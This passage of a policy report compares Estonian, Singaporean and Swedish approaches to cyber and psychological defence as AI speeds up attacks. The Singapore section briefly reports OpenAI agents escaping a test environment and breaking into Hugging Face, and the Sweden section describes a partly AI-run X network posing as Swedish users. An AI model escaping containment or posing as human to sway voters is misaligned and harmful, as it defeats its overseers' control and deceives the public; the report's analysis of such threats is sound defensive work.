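The second policy deals with forgery. An attacker who can fake a minister's voice or an official's signature can do harm without disabling anything, so citizens, banks and software need a reliable way to check what is genuine. The proposed "national trust backbone" would consist of digital identity, signatures, official registers, data exchange, audit logs and protected hosting. Parliament would name these services in law, and their public and private operators would all have to meet the same top standard.

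The authors admit that such a backbone would be the most rewarding target in the country, but they would rather spend heavily on a few strong services than rely on many weak ones. Operators would run several login methods at once, on different technology, so that one flaw could not disable them all. Every important register entry would carry a signature and a link to earlier entries, which would expose silent tampering that a plain backup cannot detect. AI agents acting for people or agencies would get credentials for a single job and lose them when it ended.

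The third policy would make minimum security standards a condition of operating. Every regulated system would need a short list of protections, whatever its owner's risk assessment concluded, and independent auditors would inspect the systems the country cannot do without. The regulator could "ground" an unsafe system, as an aviation authority grounds aircraft, by suspending it or ordering a switch to a tested fallback. Courts could review the order quickly. Ministries would write the tougher standard into their purchasing contracts, which should push suppliers to meet it for other customers too.

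The paper argues that even a patient state attacker starts with unpatched software and default passwords because they are easy to exploit, and that closing these off forces it to use methods it would rather keep in reserve. Finland's experience gives some support to compulsory measures, since voluntary cooperation there had not improved critical firms' cyber defences. But the power to suspend a system is only as useful as the fallback available, because a regulator that suspends a payment network by mistake causes the disruption an attacker wants.

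The fourth policy is to defend "at machine speed". Parliament would authorise the state's cyber defenders in advance to act on systems inside Estonia under specific conditions. The rationale is that an attacker who needs only hours will have finished before anyone obtains permission. Courts would review the defenders' actions afterwards, and data protection law would still apply in full. The proposal leaves the conditions for legislators to define, which is probably the hardest part.

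The state would also keep an automatically updated map of its systems, with their owners, suppliers and weak points, so that defenders know what they are protecting. It would retire any system that has no owner. The regulator would cap the number of internet-facing entry points and privileged accounts at each organisation it supervises, and lower the cap every year. AI tools would sort alerts, predict which flaws attackers are likely to use and contain minor incidents without waiting for a person. Restricting automatic containment to minor incidents is sensible, because a response to a false alarm could disrupt a hospital. But it also means that software would not act alone in the most serious incidents, where delay does the most harm.

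"Total cyber defence" is the fifth policy and the one that borrows most directly from total defence. It is modelled on the Nordic countries, Singapore and Switzerland. The government would plan and fund all the country's cyber skills as one workforce, from professionals through reservists and students to citizens who can spot a phishing email. The armed forces would add cyber roles to national service. Schools would teach basic security, and university teachers would spend paid time inside the agencies they teach about. Small firms and voluntary groups would get shared tools and advice. The state would pool its rarest specialists so that any ministry could reach one at any hour, and would share with allies the skills that no country can sustain alone, such as testing new AI systems. The policy is meant to let capacity grow with the threat without a permanent payroll that a small state could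 not afford.

The last policy is to "tell the truth first". Public bodies and essential operators would have 24 hours to disclose a serious incident, using statements drafted and rehearsed beforehand. Each ministry would have one official channel and publicise it before elections, so that people know where to check a suspicious video. A standing team would explain common forms of manipulation in advance and rebut false stories. Citizens could see which officials had looked at their personal data, as Estonians have been able to since 2017, and independent overseers could inspect the defensive tools themselves. The rationale is that hostile campaigns exploit the time between an incident and its explanation, and that prompt disclosure shortens it.

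Disclosing an incident quickly also has risks. A day in, investigators often don't know what happened, and a detailed statement can lead other attackers to a flaw that nobody has fixed.

### The ID-card flaw of 2017

Estonia has already had to replace part of its digital identity system in a hurry. The chip in an Estonian ID card holds a secret key that the owner uses to log in to services and sign documents. Other people check the signature with a matching public key, and a certificate ties that key to the owner. The chips, made by the German company Infineon, had a fault in how they generated keys, so anyone with enough computing power could work out the secret key from the public one and sign as the cardholder.

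A group of researchers told RIA about the fault on August 30, 2017. The usual warning channels, including the suppliers, had failed, according to RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). Estonian experts confirmed the risk, and Prime Minister Jüri Ratas held a press conference six days after the warning. ERR News (2017) reported that the flaw affected 750,000 valid cards and that the government was recommending Mobile-ID, a separate system that uses a phone's SIM card. Internet voting went ahead with the government's approval in local elections a few weeks later, and Carmichael found no fundamental change in its use.

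RIA and Estonian companies raced to fix the cards before the researchers published on October 30, according to Valtna-Dvořák's *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (2020). Their update, released on October 25, switched the cards to another kind of cryptography that the chip already supported. Mass renewal began on October 31 and immediately ran into technical trouble, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). The cabinet met on November 2, and the next day the Police and Border Guard Board suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards.

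Estonia only suspended the affected certificates, while other countries revoked theirs, so Estonians could renew from home with a card reader. About 200,000 people had renewed by the following Friday, nearly 150,000 of them remotely, according to ERR News' *President Kaljulaid*. The police extended the opening hours of their service points and set up temporary ones in shopping centres. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that people had renewed 494,000 cards by the end of March 2018, or 95 percent of those in electronic use. The authorities revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, most of which nobody had used online for a year.

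RIA knew of no case in which the flaw had been abused. But Carmichael learned from interviews that, after the suspension, officials found a working exploit for sale on the dark web. The government's openness also drew criticism from the journalist Aivar Pau, who accused it of spreading unjustified panic. A former president and a former minister replied that a cover-up would have been far worse.

Estonia got through the crisis mainly because it could leave the faulty ID cards working for 65 days while its engineers prepared the repair. Raieste and colleagues conclude that the country kept functioning because people had more than one way to prove who they were, but this is only part of the explanation. Mobile-ID, the fallback, had about 134,000 users before the crisis, while some 520,000 of the affected cards were in electronic use, so it could have replaced roughly a quarter of them.

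### If the exploit had come within hours

Without those 65 days, the government would have had to choose on August 30 between suspending the certificates at once and leaving the cards working, accepting that some signatures would be forgeries. Suspension would have come nearly eight weeks before an update existed and left most card users without an electronic identity. Valtna-Dvořák lists what an outright revocation would have disrupted, including digital health systems, tax and customs services, financial transactions and document exchange between government offices.

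The cost of breaking keys gave Estonia some protection in 2017. Two cryptographers thought that graphics cards might cut the average energy cost to $2,000 per key, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017). Breaking the keys of all 760,000 identity cards would then have cost about $1.5 billion, so an attacker would have picked victims whose signatures were worth the money. AI that only wrote the attack software faster would not have changed this sum, because most of the cost was computation. Cost might not protect a central signing service in this way, since a single break-in through a software flaw could expose every user.

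Authority granted in advance would have helped less than the doctrine suggests. The police suspended the certificates a day after the cabinet decided, so a faster legal procedure would have saved about a day. Writing the repair took eight weeks, and getting it onto people's cards took months more. AI may well shorten the writing, but half a million people would still have to find their card readers to install the repair.

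The researchers also warned Estonia about the flaw two months before they published. If an attacker had used AI to find it first, Estonia would have had no warning.

The most useful preparation is therefore a second identity system that most people already use and can take the whole load immediately. Raieste and colleagues recommend keeping fallbacks in routine use, but their timings are inconsistent. They say national identity can be down for minutes at most, yet they measure the switch to a backup in days.

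### Speed against numbers

Total defence has traditionally relied on having many people and enough time to mobilise them. Volunteers cannot stop an intrusion that spreads in seconds, because it will have spread before they can log in. Automatic defences, and the few people who configure them beforehand, have to stop such attacks.

More people would not necessarily have sped up the technical repair in 2017 either. An inquiry led by Ottis found that Estonia had very few specialists in ID-card security and, before the flaw was discovered, no adequate system for responding to one, according to ERR News' *TTÜ cybersecurity center director*. The researcher Paršovs told the University of Tartu that only a handful of people fully understood the card, and they were busy keeping it running. Volunteers who had never worked on the chip would have needed training from those same people, who had no time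 to provide it.

Volunteers can even add risk, because they need access to a hospital's network to repair it, and every extra account is another possible way in. The doctrine's cap on privileged accounts is therefore hard to reconcile with its call for a large reserve. One solution would be to give reservists credentials that last for one job, as the authors propose for AI agents, but somebody has to vet the reservists and set this up in peacetime. *"Analogue" And "Digital" Reserve Forces* likewise says that the effectiveness of cyber reserves depends on training, secure access and a clear legal framework. The legal status of civilians who join in cyber operations is another difficulty, which Ukraine has faced in wartime.

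Numbers on paper can also mislead because many people with the right skills already work for banks, telecoms companies or the state, and their employers will want them too in a national attack. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Insights from the exploratory research activity on regions* found that Estonia's cyber sector has trouble finding and keeping talent. Members of the Cyber Defence Unit who live abroad may be especially valuable because an attack on Estonia is less likely to tie up their employers.

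In recovery, by contrast, having many people can help a great deal, as the ID-card case shows. A few specialists wrote the update, but hundreds of thousands of people installed it, most of them at home in the early days, and police staff helped those who couldn't. Similarly, after a large break-in, somebody has to inspect hundreds of machines, reinstall them, reset passwords and find out which records are still correct. Much of this is routine work that a trained volunteer can do from a checklist. Before an attack, the reserve could also track down forgotten systems and help small firms meet the minimum standards.

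Checking messages also works better when many people do it. RIA registered a record 10,185 incidents in 2025, most of them fraud, phishing and malicious redirects (*Cyber Security in Estonia*, 2026). These attacks often depend on someone believing a message. Raieste and colleagues want people to check the channel a message came through before they believe it, which is more realistic than expecting them to spot a good fake by eye. A citizen who does this also protects their employer. Public information works in much the same way, because librarians, teachers and local officials can pass on a confirmed message to people who have lost their connection or no longer trust what they see online.

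Manual work may matter most when computers control physical equipment. In November 2026 an attacker raised the temperature of a refrigerated display case in an Estonian supermarket to 50 degrees, according to Daily Baltic's *AI is making cyberattacks easier as Estonia prepares for growing threats* (2026). Shop staff can notice warm food and throw it away without understanding networks. Hospitals and waterworks need people who can also notice faults and respond by hand, but with much more dangerous equipment.

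Estonia has not yet had to do this on a national scale. The Government Office of Estonia's *Risks* says that no cyberattack has had a major impact so far, but considers one with significant effects likely within two years. The country has also been giving up some of its manual alternatives. RIA wrote in 2018 that for most of the nearly 5,000 services that used the ID card, meeting in person and signing by hand were no longer acceptable substitutes, though voters in 2017 could still cast paper ballots at polling stations. Volunteers would be of little use to a tax office that has no paper forms and no one who remembers how to process them.

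## Singapore: digital defence without assured access to frontier models

Singapore already has many of the compulsory measures that the Estonian doctrine recommends. Its government can order the owners of critical computer systems to protect them, and conscription gives it a large pool of trained reservists. But Singapore has no frontier model of its own and no assured access to anyone else's. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government could not use Claude Mythos Preview, which had just become the first model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network.

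### Why Singapore added a sixth pillar

Singapore marks Total Defence Day on February 15, the date British forces there surrendered to Japan in 1942. The five pillars of Total Defence in 1984 were military, civil, economic, social and psychological defence. Military defence relies on conscripts and reservists, and civil defence relies on rescue services and citizens who know first aid. Economic defence keeps businesses and supplies going. Social defence aims to stop an adversary from setting Singapore's races and religions against one another, and psychological defence concerns people's will to stand up for the country.

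The government added digital defence in 2019, seven months after it disclosed the worst data breach in the country's history. Intruders copied the personal details of 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, the largest group of public hospitals and clinics, and the prescription records of about 160,000 of them. They repeatedly searched for the records of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. An official inquiry found that some staff noticed signs of the attack but did not act in time, so better software alone would not have solved the problem.

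Ministers also worried about false stories that could divide the population. Under the digital pillar, the government therefore asks citizens to secure their devices and accounts, recognise scams and false information, and think before they share anything. These requests are not legally binding. The government uses the pillars to explain defence to the public and divide up the work, while legal obligations come from separate laws.

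### The agency, the armed forces and the exercises

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) has overseen the country's cybersecurity since 2015. It belongs to the Prime Minister's Office, but the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) manages it. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2018, CSA designates certain computer systems as critical information infrastructure, in sectors such as energy, water, banking, healthcare and transport. Their owners must report serious incidents, assess their risks, pay for regular audits and join exercises. CSA can also order an owner to take specific action, and disobeying is an offence. Finland relies more on contracts and voluntary cooperation for such measures.

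In 2022 the armed forces gained a fourth service, the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS). It gathers intelligence, defends military networks and increasingly helps to protect civilian ones. FCC Singapore, the French chamber of commerce there, describes a plan to send "sectoral cyber defence teams" from DIS into telecoms, energy, transport and other key sectors from June 2026, working closely with CSA. A team that stays with one sector can get to know its systems and staff before an emergency, whereas Estonia's volunteers might have to repair systems they have never seen.

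The teams also put skilled reservists in roles that suit them. Singaporean men serve for two years and then return for training over about a decade, so the state doesn't have to rely on volunteers. Since 2018 the armed forces have let some conscripts with cyber skills combine their service with university-level study. But civilian employers need the same specialists in an emergency, a problem that Estonia shares and that conscription cannot solve.

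CSA rehearses attacks on the critical sectors in Exercise Cyber Star. It also joins DIS in the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise, in which teams defend working models of systems such as power and water plants against live attackers. The Ministry of Defence planned a "Cyber Firing Range" that would use AI to simulate complex attacks, with the first part to open in 2026. Every February, schools and companies can practise coping with phishing emails and power cuts in Exercise SG Ready. In October 2026 CSA and Google brought together officials, infrastructure executives and AI safety experts for a discussion exercise on the risks of autonomous AI agents, according to CSA's *Press Releases*.

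### Operation Cyber Guardian

The biggest real test of these arrangements came from UNC3886, an espionage group that Google's security firm Mandiant links to China (Siew, 2026, *In new national strategy, Singapore seeks to proactively block cyber threats*). The group got into the networks of all four major telecoms operators: Singtel, StarHub, M1 and Simba Telecom. The operators detected the intruders themselves and alerted CSA and the telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The response, Operation Cyber Guardian, began in March 2025 (The Star, 2026, *Singapore mounts largest cybersecurity op against UNC3886, more than 100 cyberdefenders activated*).

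CSA's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) describes an operation that lasted more than eleven months and involved over 100 defenders. They came from CSA, IMDA, DIS, the government technology agency GovTech, the Internal Security Department and the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, and worked alongside the operators' staff. Military personnel searched private companies' networks for intruders. In her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Operation Cyber Guardian* event, the minister in charge of cybersecurity credited one specialist from DIS and another from IMDA with leading teams in this search.

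In one case UNC3886 used a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker has not yet fixed, to get past an operator's firewall. It copied a small amount of technical data, which CSA thinks was mainly about the network. In another case it installed rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, so the defenders had to check whole networks. The group also once gained limited access to critical systems but did not get far enough to disrupt services. CSA found no evidence that it had taken customer records or interrupted internet access. The defenders closed its points of entry and expanded their monitoring in case it came back.

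These findings come from an agency that helped lead the defence, and a lack of evidence is less reassuring when the intruder is skilled at hiding. The operation is still good evidence that soldiers, civil servants and rival companies in Singapore can work together for most of a year, but weaker evidence that they could stop an attack in an hour. A spy trying to stay hidden gives defenders time to mobilise, whereas an attacker trying to cut off the country's phones might do so on the first day.

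Singapore was also much slower to inform the public than the Estonian doctrine would allow. K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, named the group in July 2025, about four months into the operation. The government disclosed only in February 2026 that the targets were telecoms operators. The Record reported that officials had said they would first assess whether further disclosure was in the national interest. The delay makes more sense for espionage than for an outage, because telling the public would also have told the intruders what the defenders knew, and customers whose phones still worked could have done little with the information.

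Other companies had more reason to want it, since the same group might already be in their networks. In October 2025 the government announced that it would, for the first time, share classified threat intelligence with companies in critical sectors, according to The Star's *Singapore gov't to share classified threat intelligence with critical sectors* (2025). Owners of selected infrastructure could also get help hunting for intruders and stress-testing their systems. Sharing warnings secretly reveals less than publishing them, but only the firms the government selects receive them.

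### The advisory, the letter and the question of access

Singapore was tightening its cybersecurity rules before Mythos Preview appeared. In March 2026 CSA announced plans to require owners of critical information infrastructure to hold the highest level of its Cyber Trust Mark, a certificate of good cybersecurity practice, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. *Staying Ahead of Cyber Threats for a Secure Regional Cyberspace* (Abdul Rahman and Chairunnisa, 2026) presents that month's measures as a way to demonstrate Singapore's defensive capabilities and keep its leading role in Southeast Asian cybersecurity.

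In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. In an advisory published on April 15, CSA told organisations to fix serious flaws immediately, require more than a password at every login, and remove access rights that users did not need. The advisory created no new legal duties. According to the newspaper Dawn, CSA warned that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit "from months to hours". CSA and GovTech also sent an alert to infrastructure owners and government agencies. Two days after the advisory, Tan (2026), the senior minister of state at MDDI, said that "Pandora's box has been opened" in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference*.

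On May 5, CSA wrote to the boards and senior leaders of all owners of critical information infrastructure. The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026) treats the letter as an order. In Parliament that day, Tan said only that it set out "clear expectations", including a review of each owner's cyber risks. To compel an owner that refused to act, CSA would have to use its powers under the Cybersecurity Act, which Tan pointed out it could do.

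Tan's answer, published by MDDI (2026), gave organisations five tasks:

- They should update their risk assessments, because attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw.
- They should find out what they own, including forgotten internet-facing systems, and which outside suppliers they depend on.
- They should patch faster and monitor their systems continuously, with automated detection and a tested plan for responding.
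- They should control their own use of AI, especially where it connects to sensitive data or critical systems.
- They should use AI to detect, sort and respond to attacks.

Louis Chua, an opposition member, had asked whether the government could use Mythos. Tan replied that it could not, and that he knew of no local bank that could. He added that the government did not count on getting each new frontier model early. Because it could not test Mythos itself, the government relied on partners with access, published evaluations, threat intelligence and talks with AI companies. The Online Citizen reported that an opposition member also pressed him on what these partnerships had achieved.

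These substitutes help Singapore judge the danger more than remove it. Singapore can use AISI's published tests to estimate how well a model attacks a network. Project Glasswing's partners can find flaws in common software, and Singapore benefits when the makers publish the fixes. But nobody outside the country except attackers has much reason to look for flaws in software that only Singaporean agencies use.

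Tan also said the government was developing AI tools "in-house" so that it would not depend on any single outside party. It was testing them on its own systems and, once they were ready, would extend them to infrastructure owners. Shanmugam had called in late April for a "sovereign AI" strategy that included investment in domestic infrastructure, according to MLex's *Singapore pushes 'sovereign AI' strategy as cyber threats accelerate* (2026). Singapore also funds language models for Southeast Asia, but these cannot replace a frontier model for finding software flaws.

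### From foreign partnerships to the July rules

The government also sought closer ties with American companies. Shanmugam said that many frontier companies had engineers in Singapore and that the government worked closely with them, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Operators of critical services in Spore must urgently raise defences*. On May 20 OpenAI signed a memorandum with MDDI and committed more than S$300 million to AI in Singapore, including an applied AI laboratory. On June 12 the government and Microsoft agreed to explore ways to test the safety of frontier models, according to Lee's (2026) *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*.

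The same month, an American order cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, which showed how little such ties could guarantee. Roy Ka-Wei Lee, a computer scientist at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, called the cutoff a warning sign. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), he imagines a customer abroad checking a suspicious bank transfer with an AI assistant, which stops working because its model is no longer available. The same failure would be more serious in healthcare or public services. A country that depends on foreign AI can therefore lose services without being attacked.

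In July Kenneth Tiong, another member of Parliament, asked whether Singapore needed continued access to frontier models and, if not, how large a lag behind the frontier it could tolerate. MDDI (2026) answered that access was "helpful for specific use cases", such as advanced research. The acceptable lag depends mainly on which models attackers have. If criminals use open-weight models, a defender with the same models is no worse equipped, even if both are months behind the frontier. But a state-backed group may be able to use stronger models that their makers have not released, and Singapore's most serious known intruder appears to be such a group.

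New rules in July made boards accountable for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. They were firmer than the May letter, which set out expectations, but making boards accountable does not by itself shorten the time engineers need to test and install a fix. Also in July, the government introduced a home-grown detection tool. Foreign suppliers cannot withdraw the tool as long as it does not rely on a foreign model.

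In August Lee Hui Ying asked the government how it would respond to reports that OpenAI models had carried out cyberattacks autonomously. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software. MDDI (2026) referred her to Tan's answer of May 5. That answer was by then partly out of date, because Tan had said nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents run a campaign from beginning to end. He had also called such a campaign "a matter of time", but the OpenAI incident warranted a new answer.

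### The October strategy

Shanmugam launched Cybersecurity Strategy 2026 on October 13, at the annual Singapore International Cyber Week. He said Singapore would act earlier, at national scale and "at the speed of the threat" (Chee, 2026, *Singapore refreshes cyber strategy with new national tool to block malware*). To explain why companies and government had to work together, he pointed to attacks on more than 30 wind and solar installations in Poland and on a plant that supplied heat to nearly 500,000 people.

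The most concrete new measure is a protective domain name service, due in 2027. When someone opens a website, their device normally asks a domain name server for the site's numerical address. A protective server blocks access if the site is on a list of known phishing and malware sites. CSA's National Cybersecurity Command Centre will run the service. Siew expects internet providers to set up the "safe" gateways that users connect through.

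The legal basis for the service is the Online Criminal Harms Act, which came into force in 2024. It lets the authorities direct individuals, companies and internet providers to block or remove content they suspect people are using to commit crimes. The service leaves most of the work to internet providers and protects ordinary users without requiring them to do anything. CSA promises to check each site before blocking it. Anyone whose site it blocks can ask for reconsideration and then appeal under the Act.

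The national filter suits a threat that spreads through badly protected households and small firms. Chee reports that CSA detected 284,300 infected systems in Singapore in 2025, up from 117,300 the year before. Attackers can use an infected home computer to attack others, and the filter helps even if the computer's owner knows nothing about total defence. But it can block only sites already identified as malicious. Criminals can use AI to make new sites quickly, and an intruder who exploits a flaw in a company's firewall may not need anyone to visit a website.

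The government also plans to use the "best available" AI models for cyber defence, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026). This is sensible, but the companies that make the models and the governments that regulate them decide which ones Singapore can use. The strategy gives Singapore no power to make Anthropic or OpenAI sell it a model, or to make Washington permit the sale.

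Several smaller measures followed within days. Singapore formed a task force on AI-enabled cyber threats (CNA, *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026). CSA opened a helpline for organisations that suffer a cyber incident. It also issued guidance that owners of critical information infrastructure should move to quantum-resistant encryption by 2031.

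Foreign governments also help, mostly with information and training. Singapore held a cyber policy dialogue with the United States on the day it launched the strategy, and announced cooperation agreements with India and Poland the next day. It also promised S$30 million over five years for cybersecurity training and cooperation in Southeast Asia, according to CSA. These ties may give Singapore earlier warning of an attack, but that would not replace a model that a supplier has withdrawn.

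Singapore is putting some money into domestic alternatives. In November CSA awarded S$5.6 million to 13 companies for work on threats from AI and quantum computing, an average of about S$430,000 each. Gwenda Fong, who now leads the agency, spoke the same day about building capabilities Singapore could depend on, according to CSA's *Speeches*. The awards may produce useful security products, but they are far smaller than OpenAI's S$300 million commitment and will not reduce Singapore's dependence on foreign frontier models by much.

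### The agreement with Anthropic

On October 14, the day after the strategy's launch, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum of understanding with MDDI. The two sides plan technical exchanges on evaluating models, testing standards and responding to incidents (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). They will also cooperate on research into how people adopt AI and on responsible use by companies and government. The memorandum did not include a sum of money.

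Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said Singapore had no priority access to unreleased models. Singaporean organisations could apply to the company's cyber verification programme, like those elsewhere. Sellitto also promised to share information about cyber incidents as quickly as the company responsibly could, which fell short of the prompt notification Shanmugam had asked for. A memorandum like the one between Singapore and Anthropic normally sets out intentions and creates no enforceable duty.

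Singaporeans use Claude at nearly six times the rate expected from the country's population, according to Anthropic's index. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026, but these investments had not given the government access to Mythos in May or priority over other customers in October.

Heavy use also gives Singapore more to lose. Koh reports that more than 1,500 GovTech officers use Anthropic's coding tool to help build and maintain the country's digital services. If the company withdrew it, existing services could keep running, but GovTech would have to repair and update them without a tool its staff had become used to. This would do the most harm when many urgent fixes were needed at once.

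Constantin compares the memorandum with European Union law, which lets the AI Office demand documents and request access to frontier models. The office has still struggled to get what it wants, including for Mythos. If the EU has this difficulty despite its large market and legal powers, Singapore could not expect much more from a law of its own. Singapore may even get more information by cooperating than by demanding it, as long as the company sees a benefit.

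Singapore's role as a business hub could also expose it to changes in American policy. Constantin says that OpenAI and Google have sold advanced AI to Singapore-registered branches of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three Chinese companies on a Pentagon list. American export controls do not currently restrict Singapore. Anthropic denies Chinese-owned companies access to its frontier models, wherever those companies operate, and has asked Washington for broader controls. If Washington decided that too much AI was reaching Chinese firms through Singapore, it might tighten the rules for the whole country, including its hospitals and security agencies.

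### Whether the old way of defending still works

In his May answer, Tan described AI-enabled cyber risk as "an amplification of an existing systemic risk", and Mythos as one more step along a continuum. He said GPT-5.5 had comparable skills and open models would probably catch up within months. On this view, organisations should mostly follow long-standing expert advice, but faster and with more attention from their leaders. David Koh, who led CSA from its founding until he retired on July 1, drew a more radical conclusion, summarised in the headline of his first interview afterwards, CNA's *AI cyberattacks mean we can't defend ourselves the same way as before* (2026).

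Later evidence supports Tan on the nature of the attacks. When Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November, it found no new kinds of weakness being exploited. Installing updates and removing forgotten servers would have made an organisation safer. AISI's December test on a hardened network is more worrying, but its software lacked recent patches and nobody was watching for intruders, so even that result does not show that basic security measures no longer work.

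Koh is more convincing on how defenders should work. Faster attacks can defeat a method of defence even if the underlying threat is the same. Tan himself told Parliament that attackers could exploit flaws "much faster than our traditional patching cycles can address", which is hard to reconcile with relying on patching, however urgently a board demands it. An organisation that takes months to patch would still be too slow for an exploit that arrives within a week, even if it halved that time. It needs to detect intruders automatically, limit how far they can get and keep working while it repairs the damage.

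By October the government had moved most of the way to this position. National blocking of dangerous sites, continuous monitoring and AI-assisted detection all reduce how many decisions people have to make during an attack. Ministers still describe AI as a faster form of an old problem. They may be right to, because a company told that everything has changed could neglect the simple repairs that stop most intruders. The remaining weakness is smaller firms that cannot afford the new methods. CSA says it pays up to 70 percent of the cost of security advice for eligible firms and has supported a centre that offers cybersecurity health checks and help with recovery.

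### Public attention and the state's powers over speech

Ong Weichong's worry about public attention is based on the January 2025 survey in which only 8 percent of respondents named defence as their top concern. This is weak evidence, because people who put the cost of living first may still be willing to defend the country, and the question does not measure whether they update their phones. The survey also came before the government disclosed the UNC3886 intrusions.

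Low public attention does more harm in some parts of digital defence than in others. A telecoms engineer can remove an intruder whether or not the public is interested, but a scam works by persuading someone, and Tan told Parliament that criminals can now clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. Some protection is automatic. Ong Kok Wee (2026), a senior CSA official, said in the speech *Cyber Public-Private Partnerships* that a Google tool had blocked 2.9 million malicious apps in Singapore. This spares people from having to recognise every threat, although it makes another part of the defence depend on a foreign company.

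Singapore has also given its ministers wide powers over false statements online. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets a minister order the correction or removal of a false statement of fact when the minister considers action in the public interest. Anyone challenging an order must appeal to that minister before going to the High Court. Under the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021, the home affairs minister can order platforms to block accounts suspected of taking part in a foreign campaign. Appeals go to a special tribunal, and the law sharply limits court review.

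Human Rights Watch and other critics say that such laws let the government punish dissent and make people afraid to speak. The first recipients of orders under the 2019 law included an opposition party and two opposition politicians. The Online Citizen has also received orders, and in 2023 the government barred the site from earning revenue from its pages. The government answers that a correction order normally leaves the original statement online, with a link to the official reply, so readers can judge for themselves. The Court of Appeal upheld the law as constitutional in 2021.

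The critics' objection matters for defence as well as for free speech. A quick correction can help when a forged message tells people to withdraw their savings or avoid a hospital. The law can make a website display the correction, but it only helps if readers believe it. If the same ministers correct their political opponents, some people will suspect that the next correction is political, and an adversary can encourage that suspicion. Independent fact-checkers or a court could make the first decision, though they might take longer than a minister.

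A narrower Singaporean law, passed in 2024, bans realistic digital fakes, including AI-generated ones, that show election candidates saying or doing things they did not say or do. It covers favourable fakes as well as hostile ones. The law applies only during the election period, so a forged video of a minister announcing a bank closure at any other time would still fall under the older, broader powers.

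## Sweden: psychological defence and AI persuasion

Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency works only against influence from abroad. Its methods are milder than those of Singapore, where a minister can order a website to correct a false statement. The agency relies mainly on warnings, training and exercises, assuming that people who know about manipulation will resist it. Researchers have recently tested that assumption against chatbots that argue with one person at a time.

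### From wartime censorship to the present agency

During the Second World War, Sweden's State Information Board countered hostile propaganda by monitoring the press and checking private letters, telegrams and phone calls. Critics called this censorship, according to Finabel (2025), a Brussels body that promotes cooperation between European armies. The Cold War boards that followed were more restrained. From 1954 they planned how authorities and media would inform the public in a war, and they studied Swedes' will to resist. The government closed the last of them, the National Board of Psychological Defence, at the end of 2008, when invasion seemed remote.

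Prime Minister Stefan Löfven announced a new agency for psychological defence in 2018. It began work on January 1, 2022, a general election year (Euronews, 2022). The government's *Nationell strategi för psykologiskt försvar* makes psychological defence an integral part of total defence. Two of the strategy's four pillars are countering "undue information influence" and strengthening the will to defend the country. Even a true statement can be part of an attack, because influence is undue when those behind it hide who they are or what they want (*Psychological defence*, on the Swedish authorities' emergency information site, Krisinformation.se).

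The Psychological Defence Agency may deal only with "antagonistic foreign powers", according to its *Our mission*. The proposal to create it raised political concerns, and its leaders have stressed that they cannot act against content from Sweden, according to News Sniffer's *Sweden Is Not Staying Neutral in Russia’s Information War*.

This limit mattered within weeks of the agency's opening. Posts and videos, many in Arabic, claimed that Swedish social services were abducting Muslim children. Swedish courts can place a child in care without the parents' consent, so some of the distress was real, and the claims were false mainly about the motive. The agency could trace the foreign accounts that spread the story and advise the social services, while other authorities explained the law in several languages. But parents in Sweden who protested against a care order were exercising their freedom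 of speech, and the agency had no authority over them.

A second large campaign followed in 2023, after burnings of the Koran in Sweden. That August the government gave the agency a new assignment and more money. The minister for civil defence, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, called public awareness "the most important tool we have", according to the Government of Sweden's *New assignment and increased funding to Psychological Defence Agency* (2023).

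### Training and the brochure

Most of the agency's work is preventive. It provides training and exercises for other authorities, municipalities, regions and companies. Media companies can ask for its help without giving it any say over what they publish. Verksamt, the state's website for businesses, suggests that employers teach staff to watch for content that provokes strong emotions, look for confirmation from several sources and share only verified material.

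The civil contingencies agency also sent every household a brochure, *In Case of Crisis or War*, in 2018 and a much expanded version in 2024. Besides giving advice on water, food and shelter, it states that any report of a Swedish surrender is false. People who remembered that sentence could dismiss a convincing wartime video of the prime minister announcing surrender without having to judge whether it was real. But a brochure can prepare people in this way only for messages the government can predict.

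### The Holiday network

*Nätverket Holiday* (2026) is the Psychological Defence Agency's most detailed account of an AI-driven campaign, published two weeks before the general election of September 13. It describes a partly AI-run network of about 1,200 accounts on X, which the agency named Holiday. The network made more than 50,000 posts, comments and shares aimed at Sweden and several other countries.

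In spring 2025 the Swedish accounts took both sides of the same arguments, some supporting the government and others opposing it. Each kept to a few interests, such as immigration, the economy or the climate. They also chatted about football and upcoming holidays, probably to seem human. All the accounts were over ten years old, had recently changed their names and used false location data to appear to be in Sweden.

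The network went quiet in late 2025 and returned some months later, larger and more skilful. It was active around the clock, used sarcasm and humour, and replied directly to well-known Swedish accounts. It concentrated on trending topics and joined pile-ons against politicians, authorities, companies and news outlets. Its posts got more views and likes than before, and real users replied to them.

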